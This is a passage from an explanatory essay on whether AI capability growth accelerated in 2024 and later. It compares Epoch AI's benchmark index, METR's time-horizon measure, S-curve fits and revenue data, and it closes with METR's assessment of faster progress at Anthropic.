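Repeating the comparison on easier and harder tasks helps because the test's effect on scores differs between them, while the models' ability is the same. For example, when ability is 3, the mostly hard and mostly easy mixes of ten tasks have both gained 24.1 points over the previous year.

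| Mix | Next gain if ability keeps its pace | Next gain if the pace rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard | 28.8 | 40.5 |
| Mostly easy | 15.1 | 19.2 |

A real acceleration makes both gains larger than steady growth would. The gain on the mostly easy mix still shrinks, from 24.1 to 19.2 points, so a slowdown on an old benchmark doesn't by itself rule out a real acceleration.

The last check is to see whether the acceleration appears on another scale, preferably one whose makers measured difficulty in a different way.

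### Epoch's search for a break

Combining many benchmarks into one index allows several of these checks to be done at once. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could reveal a real acceleration by using simulated data in which they knew the true trend. In one example, 600 models appear over a decade, and their capability rises steadily until 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers keep only scores between 5% and 95%.

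They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the leading models, letting the data determine the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all the models had accelerated. It took about as long to detect a fourfold or eightfold acceleration. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

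The test's weakness is that it often reports an acceleration when there is none. In simulations without any acceleration, it did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the test never misses a real doubling. With a 38% false-alarm rate, a positive result raises that chance to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation. Each simulated benchmark also has a single difficulty, so the 38% doesn't include false alarms that arise when a real benchmark's curve differs from the shape the test assumes.

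On real data, the test put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. When they included sparser data from before 2023, the break moved to mid-2024 and growth after it was about 1.7 times as fast. Both results fall below the threshold, so the test did not detect an acceleration. But it produces so many false alarms that a result slightly above 2 would not have been conclusive either.

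### A bend or a jump?

Epoch AI has since repeated the analysis on its public index with more data.

| Analysis | Data up to | Earlier rate (a year) | Later rate (a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one bend | November 2025 | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, one bend | December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, two separate lines | September 2026 | 6 points | 14 points | about 2.2 |

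For the second analysis, Epoch AI used 17 record-setting models and placed the bend on 8 April 2024. It then resampled the data many times and refitted the line. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of acceleration.

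Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing looks odd at first, because the 90% interval for the date of the bend ends in August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September.

A jump in capability could explain the mismatch. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and predicting later results, mainly up to six months ahead. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best description overall was two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single bent line can't include a jump, so it has to bend early to reach the higher level in time.

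In Epoch AI's newest figures, the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. The two lines cross in about February 2024 if they are extended backwards, but that doesn't mean that anything special happened then.

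Since the jump, progress in Epoch's data has been fast but has not accelerated further. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, half a point above the reasoning line. No model had beaten that score by 1 September, when the line had reached about 165. That shortfall is well within the usual scatter, but it isn't a sign of another acceleration.

Two lines may also oversimplify the trend. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures in the April comparison, and Ho and colleagues point out that real accelerations might build up gradually. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained for those conditions, or the year of data from before reasoning models may be too short to show a change.

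### METR's time horizon as a second scale

Epoch's index infers the difficulty of a benchmark from the models' scores on it, using an assumed curve. METR's time horizon takes difficulty from people instead. In the version that Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analysed, METR had 170 tasks ranging from small software jobs to machine-learning projects that take an expert about eight hours. For each AI model, METR fits

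p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β is the slope. This is the usual logistic curve with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. These figures imply a shallow curve, with β of about 0.59. On that curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

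The horizon's growth also sped up in 2024. METR's researchers identified a possible shortening of its doubling time from seven months to four, which Ho and colleagues convert to a 1.75-fold speed-up. In its one-bend analysis, Epoch found a smaller speed-up of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

Unlike a benchmark score, the horizon can in principle grow without limit, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. METR's range for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Globaia shows the record reaching roughly 17 hours by April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

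The logarithmic scale also relies on the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. If going from one-day to two-day tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, the doubling time will shorten even while skill grows steadily.

### How independent are the two scales?

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two measures that rise steadily over time will correlate strongly.

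Both scales sped up in 2024, which is more informative because they measure difficulty in such different ways. If benchmark creators kept choosing questions slightly too hard for the models, Epoch's index could curve upward, but the time people need for METR's tasks wouldn't change. The agreement is good evidence that the 2024 acceleration isn't only a product of the benchmarks' S-shaped curves.

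The scales are also less independent because they track many of the same models, so one unusually strong release lifts both. Epoch cautions that all three of its accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The essay *General capability* adds that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning they partly reflect the systems they are supposed to measure.

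Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold.

The combined revenue of two companies can grow at an accelerating rate even if neither company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. An apparent acceleration in total revenue therefore needs the same kind of check as one in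 a benchmark average.

### An S-curve in ability itself

Ge and colleagues argue that AI capabilities may be about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the curve had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025.

The S-curves in the earlier examples come from the limits of a test and affect A″ in the two-term split. METR's formula already allows for those limits by converting success rates into task lengths. Anyone who says the horizon follows an S-curve over time is claiming that progress in ability is itself slowing down, which means x″ is negative.

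The S-curve fitted the past data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, had most of the influence on the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one.

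The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve falls to half its initial value by the turning point. If the S-curve's turning point was in June 2025, the doubling time should have been twice as long then as in the early years, but METR and Epoch both found that it had shortened.

Later results contradict the fit more directly. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which this fit places in June 2025. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of just under three hours. Given the reported error, the curve could have been at most about 20 minutes above that in November 2025. It must have been lower in June, so its ceiling can't be higher than about six and a half hours.

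METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to almost four hours. Raising the fitted S-curve's ceiling in proportion brings it to about nine hours, still below the estimates for both Claude models. The fit placed the turning point too close to the present, a common error when S-curves are fitted early. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling remains possible.

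Ge and colleagues also offer a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They argue that a new technology can take over as an old one levels off, making overall progress look exponential until the breakthroughs stop.

They prove a simplified version of this for the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Each curve grows almost exponentially before its turning point. With three curves whose turning points are three units apart, the product's growth rate is about 3 at first, then about 2 between the first and second turning points, 1 between the second and third, and 0.2 soon after the last. In noisy data, the first part of this decline could easily look like steady exponential growth.

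However, it could not be mistaken for a shortening doubling time, because every factor's proportional growth rate falls from the start, and so the product's does too. The simplified version therefore can't explain the speed-up in 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can, because its reasoning factor applies only to reasoning models and can produce a jump followed by a period of faster growth.

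In that fitted model, the basic factor reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning factor was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the long horizons from early 2026 don't count against it as they do against the single S-curve. Horizons from late 2026 would test it better, but METR's tasks may no longer be long enough to measure them reliably. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and present levelling off as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

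### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

The most recent evidence suggests faster progress. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

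This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch's straight line, which follows the best public model from any company. One company can speed up while the overall record keeps improving at the same rate, and METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Those unreleased models matter a great deal because one model accounts for most of the acceleration among public models. Epoch's scores for Anthropic's public models rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is 16 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models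 alone could be read as a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's reservations about the measurement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.
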